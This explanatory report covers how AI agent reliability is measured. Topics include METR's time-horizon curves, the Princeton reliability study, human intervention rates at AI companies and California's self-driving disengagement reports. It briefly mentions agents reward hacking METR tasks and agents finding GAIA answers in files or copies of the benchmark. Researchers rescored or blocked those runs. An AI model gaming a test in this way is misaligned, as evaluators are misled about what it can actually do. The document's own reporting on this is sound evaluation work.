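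METR puts the average slope at roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. In the formula above, which METR also uses, this corresponds to a *β* of about 0.87. Using 0.6 as *β* would cause large errors at high success rates, making the 99% horizon about a tenth of its correct length.

With these average values, the Weibull and log-logistic curves are nearly the same around the 50% horizon. On a task half as long as the horizon, the Weibull curve gives 63% success and the log-logistic 65%. On a task twice as long, both give 35%. A constant hazard would give 71% and 25%. The choice of curve also makes little difference to how models rank. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted an exponential and a log-logistic curve to models' results on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The two fits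 produced very similar rankings and horizons of similar size.

At high success rates, the curves give very different answers.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/7 |
| 90% | 1/7 | 1/13 | 1/23 |
| 99% | 1/70 | 1/200 | 1/1,160 |
| 99.9% | 1/700 | 1/2,900 | 1/54,000 |

*Length of each horizon as a fraction of the 50% horizon. Calculated from the formulas, with* β *= 0.87 for the log-logistic curve and* k *= 0.6 for the Weibull.*

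An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have a 99% horizon of nearly nine minutes with a constant hazard, three minutes on the log-logistic curve and half a minute on the Weibull. An agent that can be trusted with a nine-minute job might be useful in many offices, but if it can be trusted for only half a minute, someone would need to supervise it.

These fractions depend on the slopes as well as the type of curve. In the table, the Weibull 99% horizon is about a sixth of the log-logistic one, whereas Ord gives a twentieth. Slopes of *k* = 0.6 and *β* = 1.13, for example, would produce his figure. Slopes fitted to single models vary even more widely. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports slopes that imply a 99% horizon of about 1/74 of the 50% horizon for o3 in METR's older data, but about 1/1,950 for Claude Opus 4.6 in the newer data. Both figures come from the log-logistic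 curve, so choosing the right type of curve would not be enough to determine the 99% horizon.

The human results are a reason not to take any of these extrapolations literally. With *k* at 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, the Weibull formula implies that people reach 99% reliability only on tasks shorter than a tenth of a second. Skilled professionals are plainly more reliable than that, so a curve can fit the middle of the range well and still give absurd predictions at the extreme.

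### Why more data would be needed

METR has too few tests to show which curve is right. In March 2026 it compared several curves by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and checking how well it predicted the missing results. The Weibull curve did about as well as the usual log-logistic. A log-logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, which suggests that much of the variation in slope between models is noise. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he considers the 99% horizon very uncertain.

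The two curves differ most on short tasks, where failures are rare. At the length where the log-logistic curve predicts 99% success, the Weibull curve with the same average values predicts about 97%. In 100 tasks, that is the difference between one failure and three, which could easily be chance. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks for each band of task lengths. If each band covered a fourfold range, covering one second to 20 hours would take about eight bands, or roughly 2,400 tasks. METR has about 230. Each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) would require about ten times as many tasks.

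Running the same few tasks thousands of times would not be a substitute, because it would not show how the agent performs on kinds of work it had not tried. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults. If 2% of them were broken or unfair, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. Many would have to be very short as well, and METR finds it hard to design short tasks and time people on them accurately.

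Failures on easy tasks already distort the results. The log-logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when an agent fails a few of them, the fitted curve becomes shallower everywhere. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

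Even the 80% horizon is disputed. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, built a statistical model that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. He estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task only if the task took a person less than a minute. METR's estimate was 15 minutes. METR's researchers replied that their curve already reflects the spread in difficulty, since they fit it to all the tasks at each length. One statistician who works with them had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the spread in Moss's model was too wide because it included errors in task lengths that were estimated rather than timed.

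### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Differences in task difficulty also undermine the evidence for a falling hazard. If half the light bulbs in a box are poorly made and half are well made, many will fail in the first months and few will fail later. The failure rate falls, even though no bulb has improved with age, because the poorly made ones have already burned out.

The same can happen with tasks. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes.

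| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | All tasks, if one constant hazard applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% | 58% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 34% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 12% |

*Illustrative calculation. The last column starts from the one-hour average and squares the success rate at each doubling.*

The average success rate falls much more slowly than it would under a single constant hazard rate, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the agent became less likely to fail as it worked.

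Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper, and Zhao has since proved that any log-logistic curve with *β* of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, if their difficulty varies in the right way. Even tasks with a rising hazard could produce the same curve. The same holds for any Weibull curve with *k* below 1, so the finding that changed Ord's mind does not show that hazards fall within a task. METR also observes each task at only one length, so reading any fitted curve as describing an agent's progress through a task requires assuming that the first hour of a two-hour task is like a one-hour task.

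METR's tasks differ in difficulty even when they are the same length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 26 models on 228 tasks, most of which each model had attempted several times. They calculated that if success depended only on the model and the length of the task, about 60% of these sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. They also found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, though it rises steadily outside that range. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

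Repeated attempts can avoid this problem. If the hazard within each task is constant, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, and so does requiring two successes in a row. Two attempts at a one-hour task should then both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task, however much the tasks differ in difficulty, provided the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. The hazard rises during tasks if double successes at one hour are more common than single successes at two hours, and falls if they are rarer.

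Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling hazard for any model. For all five leading models in METR's older data, the results pointed to a rising hazard. GPT-5 succeeded twice in a row on a task about as often as it would succeed once on a task 1.2 times as long. If the hazard were constant, the longer task would have to be twice as long. A rising hazard would fit Sinha and colleagues' finding that models become less accurate after making mistakes.

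The result is fragile, though. In the newer data, when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed completing, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. Even where the test points to a rise, the cause may be the tasks themselves, because a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent. To tell whether this is the cause, researchers would have to test agents on the same task cut to several lengths, which METR's data do not include.

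### Slips and inability

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had had a 50% chance of success, six attempts at a task would have all succeeded or all failed only about 3% of the time.

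GPT-5's 50% success rate on two-hour tasks therefore mostly reflects which tasks it can do, and less how often it fails at tasks it can do. If it succeeded half the time on the third of tasks with mixed results, two-thirds of its failed attempts would come from tasks it never completed and one-third from tasks it sometimes completed. Unlimited retries, with a perfect check on each result, would then raise its success rate from 50% to at most 67%. Of the two agents compared earlier, GPT-5 is more like Agent A, which always failed the same tasks, than Agent B, which failed at random.

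Ord's half-life can still be useful as a description. Suppose that each extra hour of work has some chance of including a step the agent cannot do. Longer tasks would be more likely to contain such a step, so average success would fall along the same exponential curve, even if the agent always succeeded or always failed at any given task. The curve alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent fails because it makes random mistakes or because it lacks a skill.

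Voting and retries reduce slips, but an agent that lacks a skill needs more training, a better tool or a person to take over that part. If most failures come from missing skills, a user who has learned which jobs the agent can do may be able to leave it alone with some tasks that are much longer than its average horizon.

However, "every time" and "never" are only approximate when they rest on a handful of attempts. An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has a 53% chance of succeeding on six attempts out of six. GPT-5 may therefore fail one time in ten on some of the third of tasks that it completed every time, which is far too often for work that needs 99% or 99.9% reliability. Similarly, it may complete some of the tasks that it "never" completes if given ten or twenty attempts. It may have the skill to do others but misread them in the same way each time, in which case clearer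 instructions could help more than a better model.

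## What tests show about the reliability of AI agents

METR's chart of time horizons, the best-known record of agents' progress, tracks the length of the tasks that successive models complete 50% or 80% of the time. It shows less about whether an agent that completes a task once would do so again. Researchers at Princeton University have studied that directly by giving agents the same tasks several times, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on how often their own staff have to intervene.

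### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half.

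The people METR times are new to the project, so METR expects them to take longer than someone who already knew the code. A two-hour horizon means two hours of a newcomer's work, which might take the person who usually does it half an hour.

METR then gives the agent six independent runs at each task. Its staff look for reward hacks, in which an agent earns a passing score without doing what the task required, and rescore those runs. Finally, they fit the log-logistic curve described in the previous section and read off the task lengths at which it crosses 50% and 80%.

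The test tasks have clear instructions and criteria for success because a program has to be able to score the results. Most jobs are less clearly defined. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

### Horizons from minutes to days

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Published |
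|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | January 2026 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours | January 2026 |
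| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | March 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | – | November 2026 |

*The January figures predate a correction that METR made on 3 March 2026, so they are only a rough guide to the sizes involved.*

The correction fixed a mistake in regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from about two and a quarter hours to more than three and a half, while the estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

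The change also made progress look faster. METR had found that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. For models released since 2023, the old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days and the new ones gave 131 days (confidence interval 107 to 161). For models released since 2024, the new tasks gave 89 days. These figures also predate the correction. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, for the update that METR published in November 2026. Recent growth has clearly been faster than the long-run trend, but the estimates are too uncertain to show whether it is still speeding up.

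The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. If METR's human times were all double their true values, every horizon would be doubled too, but the time between doublings would be the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more: accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

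One kind of error could still affect the doubling time. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and agents' progress would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### Above 16 hours

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its existing tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. When METR released the set, it had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the length of the rest.

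An agent's horizon is easiest to estimate when the agent succeeds on some long tasks and fails on others. The strongest models failed few of METR's tasks, which is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) gives these figures in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, but although she works at METR, she does not take the central estimate of 12 hours literally.

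METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The reported horizon of GPT-6 Astra is a work week, which is about three times that of Claude Opus 4.6 if a week means 40 hours. In January, Cotra had guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and gave only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40.

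The models did badly on the parts of the update that required judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The failure to produce any useful tests looks more like a missing ability than unreliability, so running the same models again would probably not help. The week-long horizon therefore applies to work with a checkable result, and it gives no reason to expect that the same agent could do a week of a research manager's job half the time.

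### Whether the 80% horizon is keeping up

In the published pairs, the 80% horizon seems to be falling further behind the 50% horizon. One would expect it to catch up if agents were becoming more dependable at the tasks within their reach.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
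| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | just over 1 hour | about 11 |

*Ratios calculated from METR's estimates. The first three rows use the original tasks and predate the March correction. The last row uses the larger set and comes from after it.*

The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from a forum post by tdko, who noticed how little the 80% horizon had grown. From o3 to GPT-5, it grew by a quarter, while the 50% horizon grew by half.

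The two horizons are not independent, however, because METR derives both from one curve with two adjustable numbers, fitted to all of an agent's results. If the agent gets better at the longest tasks, the curve can become flatter, which lowers the 80% horizon even though the agent does no worse on short tasks.

The result for Claude Opus 4.6 also depends on a few failures on short tasks. In the altered record described earlier, which counts those failures as successes, the ratio drops from about 11 to about four, almost the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the failures came from faulty tasks, the ratio has hardly changed since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But if the agent really did slip, counting them as successes hides failures that a user who wants a dependable agent would need to know about.

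METR thinks the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher success rates. The evidence gives no sign that the gap between the two horizons has narrowed, but it is too weak to show whether the gap has widened.

### The Princeton reliability study

Time horizons do not show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure dependability separately from success. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to customers, changes bookings and issues refunds.

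Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set each model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, to zero where possible. The remaining differences between runs came from the computers, such as rounding errors that vary with how many requests a server is handling. The researchers also tried five rewordings of each task's instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail 20% of the time. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. A language model then searched the records for rule violations, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

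They measured outcome consistency with the (2*p* − 1)² score introduced earlier. If an agent rebooks a passenger correctly in four runs out of five, *p* is 0.8 and the task scores (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36. Three successes out of five would score only 0.04.

An early version of the paper used a formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, which made agents look less consistent than they were. The researchers explain the correction on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where they publish their scores. The new formula gives slightly inflated scores when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average over five runs, because five results cannot split evenly and are often lopsided by chance.

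Rabanser and colleagues conclude that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of development, although success rates climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. They suggest that consistent behaviour may be easier in τ-bench's customer service setting, which is more structured.

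The table shows four of the 15 agents on the tracker, chosen to cover the range of success rates.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 16.7% | 50.3% | 66.5% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
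| Robustness to rewording | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Rule-following | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Chance of repeating a success | 63% | 72% | 85% | 94% |

*Scores from Princeton University's tracker, except the last row, which is calculated from the success rate and outcome consistency as explained below.*

### What the scores reward

Agent 1 fails five times out of six, yet its outcome consistency is nearly as high as Agent 4's, because failing the same task every time also counts as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, so that a weak but predictable agent could score well. Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent would probably rather know how likely it is to do a task correctly again after doing it correctly once.

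That can be worked out from the published scores. Because (2*p* − 1)² equals 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is a quarter of the shortfall in consistency. For Agent 4, a quarter of 0.15 is 0.0375, which becomes 0.047 after a correction for having only five runs. Subtracting this from the success rate of 0.80 gives 0.753, the chance that two attempts at a randomly chosen task both succeed. Dividing by 0.80 gives 94%. (The calculation assumes that repeated runs of a task are independent and that the tracker averages both scores over the same tasks.)

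By this measure, Agent 1 would fail to repeat 37% of its successes, and Agent 4 only 6%. The improvement looks much smaller when measured by outcome consistency, which rose only from 0.80 to 0.85. Agent 4 is still far from dependable, since a business that saw it process a refund correctly could expect it to get the same refund wrong about one time in 17. About 77% of Agent 4's failures would also recur on a second attempt.

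The small gains in overall reliability are partly a result of how the researchers built the score. It averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and every agent on the tracker already scores at least 0.84 for robustness, which limits how much the average can rise. Progress in capability does seem to improve reliability somewhat, since the six agents with the highest overall reliability are also the six with the highest success rates.

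Most of the difference between Agent 1 and Agent 4 comes from predictability, which the researchers measured as calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident on a task it completed than on one it failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always claims 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because its confidence is the same whether it completes a task or fails.

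Agent 4's overall confidence roughly matches how often it is right, but with a discrimination score of 0.54, its confidence barely helps to identify which results are wrong. A manager who wanted to check only the most doubtful fifth of its work would have trouble finding it. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

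Agents had more trouble with reworded instructions than with broken tools. Most coped well when a tool timed out or returned an error, but some did worse when "cancel my subscription" became "end my plan". The top agent on the tracker scores 0.84 for robustness to rewording, which means it lost about a sixth of its successes. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem.

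Newer models broke far fewer rules than older ones. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues keep rule-following out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. A language model decided what counted as a violation, so some of these results may reflect its mistakes.

### Few tasks, and some faulty ones

The study covers only a small part of what agents do. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times, for a total of 130 runs per agent. Even if an agent succeeded in every run and the runs were independent, the results would only show with 95% confidence that its failure rate was below about 2.3%. The test is therefore too small to confirm the 99.9% to 99.999% reliability that the researchers want for high-stakes work.

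On GAIA, some agents could find the correct answer in a file they had access to, and some went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The researchers blocked both routes before producing the final results. They also fixed a fault that had made agents fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet. Such faults can distort reliability scores in particular. For example, an agent that solves a task will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

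Each benchmark used only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. METR's experience suggests that the effect of this choice varies. When METR switched testing systems, o3's horizon on the original tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78, but the two systems gave nearly identical results on the enlarged set. A scaffold designed to catch errors could matter much more. For example, GPT-6 Astra's scores held up better on long sequences when it worked inside Codex.

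### How often people still step in

An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks can be a useful assistant if someone reviews its work. Rabanser and colleagues see this as one reason coding assistants spread so quickly. Without review, every failure reaches the customer. How often an agent needs human help is therefore a more direct sign of its autonomy than a benchmark score.

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Since that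 figure covers only successful tasks, agents must have completed fewer than half of all such tasks without help. If they succeeded on 70% of them, for example, the unaided share would be below 35%.

A second report from the company followed in November. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own. Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations in which a model learns, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a finished model. A researcher could reasonably let an agent monitor a training run overnight but not let it change the inference code.

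Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data contradict METR's chart. He estimated METR horizons for models used inside OpenAI and Google from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, his estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as the one Google found. Other ratios he gives imply that those company horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

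Naam is right that real work is harder for agents than METR's tasks, and METR would agree. The size of the difference is less certain, because his METR figures are converted from another index and fall in a range where METR has few suitable tasks. Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks people give agents may be impossible, which would sharply lower the 80% horizon. If no one could fulfill 15% of requests, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

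Still, the OpenAI figures suggest that, in practice, the tasks agents usually complete are much shorter than those they sometimes complete. If agents complete nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon is probably a little over two hours. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes would be less than a tenth of that, whereas in METR's estimates for GPT-5, the 80% horizon is nearly a fifth of the 50% horizon.

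Google DeepMind has reported a similar dependence on people. AI wrote most of its production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). That figure does not measure how often AI fails. An engineer may steer an agent because only the engineer knows what the product should do, and a change that went through without human help may contain a mistake that nobody noticed.

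The newest models still need help. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that produces the capabilities index. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two named in the title, which lead the index.

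## The failure record of self-driving cars

For more than a decade, companies that tested self-driving cars in California had to report how often a person took over from the car, which is called a disengagement. The reports cover the years in which Waymo went from test drives with an employee at the wheel to selling rides in cars with no driver, so they could help show how quickly a machine becomes dependable. But their most quoted figure, the average distance between disengagements, rose quickly for five years and then fell, while Waymo's service kept growing.

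### What California required

From 2014 until 2026, California required every company testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report its disengagements once a year. A disengagement counted if the car left autonomous mode because it detected a failure in its own technology, or if the test driver had to take control immediately for safety. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles chose this wording to exclude routine takeovers, such as a driver switching to manual control at the end of a shift. Waymo (2016) reported 124 disengagements for the year to November 2016, although its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year.

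The reporting requirement applied only to tests on public roads. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) explains that companies did not have to report disengagements in simulation, in other states, or in commercial service under a deployment permit.

California's DMV stopped requiring disengagement reports on 28 April 2026. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must now report their total mileage, any system failure that makes a test driver take over, and hard braking during tests. They must also report immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it away or collect it. Crash reports now cover commercial service as well as tests.

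In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV justifies the change by saying that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It also describes the old rule there as covering every deactivation, even routine and precautionary ones, which contradicts its explanation when it adopted the rule. If the DMV has described its own rule in two ways, companies could easily have interpreted it differently too.

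### Takeovers by the car and by the driver

Takeovers by drivers are a better guide to how much a car still depends on a person than handovers by the car, because the car may not have detected any problem when a driver takes control. A car that hands over control has detected its own problem, and a later version might respond by pulling over.

Waymo's report for 2016 separates takeovers started by the car from those started by the driver. In a year, takeovers started by the car fell from 0.64 to 0.07 per thousand miles, while those started by the driver fell only from 0.16 to 0.13. The drop in takeovers started by the car accounted for about 95% of that year's improvement. Typical causes of these takeovers were a broken wire between the main computer and its backup, or odd readings from the GPS, steering or brakes. Drivers more often stepped in because the car had made an unwanted manoeuvre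 or misread its surroundings.

In 2023, drivers started 191 of Waymo's 212 disengagements, according to The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024).

| Reporting year | Miles per takeover started by the car | Miles per takeover started by the driver |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,600 | 6,300 |
| 2016 | 14,300 | 7,700 |
| 2023 | 174,800 | 19,200 |

*Calculated from the reported rates and counts. The 2023 row uses miles with a safety driver.*

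Between 2016 and 2023, the distance driven between takeovers started by the car doubled about every two years, while the distance between those started by the driver took more than five years to double. Waymo had moved to busier streets by 2023, so its cars may have improved faster than this on any given street. Still, a forecaster who looked only at the combined figure for 2016 would have mistaken fewer hardware and software alarms for much better driving.

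### Waymo's distance between disengagements

The official figures rose from about 1,200 to nearly 30,000 miles per disengagement in five years. Waymo (2019) gives the figures for 2017 and 2018, and IDTechEx, a market research firm, gives those for 2020 and 2021. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives those for 2025.

| Reporting year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
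|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 352,000 | about 63 | 5,595 |
| 2018 | 1.2 million | about 110 | 11,017 |
| 2020 | 630,000 | about 21 | 29,900 |
| 2021 | 2.3 million | about 290 | 8,000 |
| 2023 | 3,669,962 | 212 | 17,311 |
| 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |

*Selected years. Each runs from December to November, except 2015, which covers 14 months. Counts marked "about" are calculated from the other two columns, and the 2015 and 2016 distances from the reported counts and mileage.*

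The distance between disengagements rose through 2020, fell by nearly three-quarters in 2021, and by 2025 was still about a third below its peak. The doubling time therefore depends almost entirely on the years used to calculate it.

| Span | Change in distance | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2016 | 4.1 times | 6 months |
| 2016 to 2018 | 2.1 times | 22 months |
| 2018 to 2020 | 2.7 times | 17 months |
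| 2015 to 2020 | 24 times | 13 months |
| 2020 to 2025 | 0.64 times | none (it fell) |
| 2021 to 2025 | 2.4 times | 38 months |
| 2015 to 2025 | 15 times | 30 months |

*Calculated from the previous table, counting whole years between reports and assuming steady exponential growth within each span.*

Extending the 2015 to 2020 trend for another five years would have given a forecast of about 720,000 miles per disengagement in 2025, which is 37 times the actual figure.

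The 2020 peak is partly due to chance. With only 21 disengagements, the true average distance between disengagements could have been anywhere from about 19,600 to 48,500 miles (a 95% interval, assuming that disengagements occur independently). Chance alone could nearly account for the difference between 2020 and 2025, but it cannot explain the drop to 8,000 miles in 2021. That year, Waymo did nearly four times as much testing as in 2020 and much more of it in San Francisco. IDTechEx suggests that the city's dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians caused the fall.

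### Cruise

Cruise, a self-driving company owned by General Motors, improved much faster on the same measure. Claims Journal (2018) reports rates equivalent to one disengagement about every 56 miles in 2016 and one every 1,250 miles in 2017. For 2020, Cruise reported one every 28,520 miles, and for the second half of that year more than 60,000 miles between disengagements, as The Robot Report noted. In 2022 it had nine disengagements in just over 863,000 miles, or one every 96,000 miles, nearly. From 2017 to 2022, the distance between its disengagements doubled about every ten months.

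Cruise's 2022 figure was 12 times Waymo's for 2021 and more than five times Waymo's for 2023. Nine disengagements is a small sample, but even a cautious estimate gives about 50,000 miles per disengagement, still far more than Waymo's figure. Judged by disengagements at the start of 2023, Cruise would have looked like the company closest to dependable driverless service.

Cruise reported no disengagements for 2023, although California suspended its permits that October after one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian along the road. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver, and its robotaxi service did not return.

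Cruise's cars had also been causing problems that the reports did not capture. They froze at junctions and blocked emergency vehicles, and the DMV had already persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet in August. San Francisco officials had complained in January that driverless cars were stopping in traffic lanes, some for hours. The city learned about many of these stops from emergency calls and social media. California now requires companies to report such stops as immobilisations.

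### Why the distance misleads

A car can improve on every street while its average gets worse. Suppose a car goes 50,000 miles between disengagements in the suburbs and 5,000 in the city centre. If 90% of its test miles are in the suburbs, it averages about 26,300 miles overall. The company then moves half of its testing to the centre, and new software doubles the distance in both places. The average falls to about 18,200 miles. (The numbers are invented, but the fall is similar in size to Waymo's between 2020 and 2025.)

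Companies have good reason to move their tests like this, because they learn more on streets where the car still fails. A company could report fewer disengagements by staying in the same suburb, but Waymo wrote in 2016 that it tested to gather data, not to keep disengagements low. In 2019 it called disengagements in new territory "actually a good thing", since each one exposes a problem to fix.

The disengagement record also leaves out the places where a car does best. Once a company trusts its car in a district, it can remove the driver and start commercial service there, and those miles no longer count. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between the start of 2023 and September 2025, but less than 13 million test miles over roughly the same period, so at least four-fifths of its driving was outside the record. Waymo's 2023 figure of 17,311 miles per disengagement also leaves out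 1.2 million driverless test miles. Including them would raise it to about 22,900.

Companies had a lot of freedom to decide what to count. Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers* listed the first reports side by side. Mercedes-Benz reported 967 disengagements in 1,337 miles, Google reported 341 in 424,331, and Tesla reported none without giving its mileage. Mercedes-Benz's rate per mile was about 900 times Google's. Google's cars were probably much better, but a difference that large probably also reflects what each company chose to count.

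Another problem is that disengagement counts can depend on how well a simulator predicts the behaviour of the car and everyone around it. After a driver takes over, engineers often replay the event in a simulator to see what the car would have done. If the car would have coped, some companies leave the disengagement out and others report it.

Drivers also differ in how readily they take control. Waymo told its drivers to take control whenever they had any doubt, even about another road user. A nervous driver may step in ten times on a route where a relaxed one steps in twice. As drivers come to trust a car, they will probably step in less often, so the distance between interventions can rise without any change in the software.

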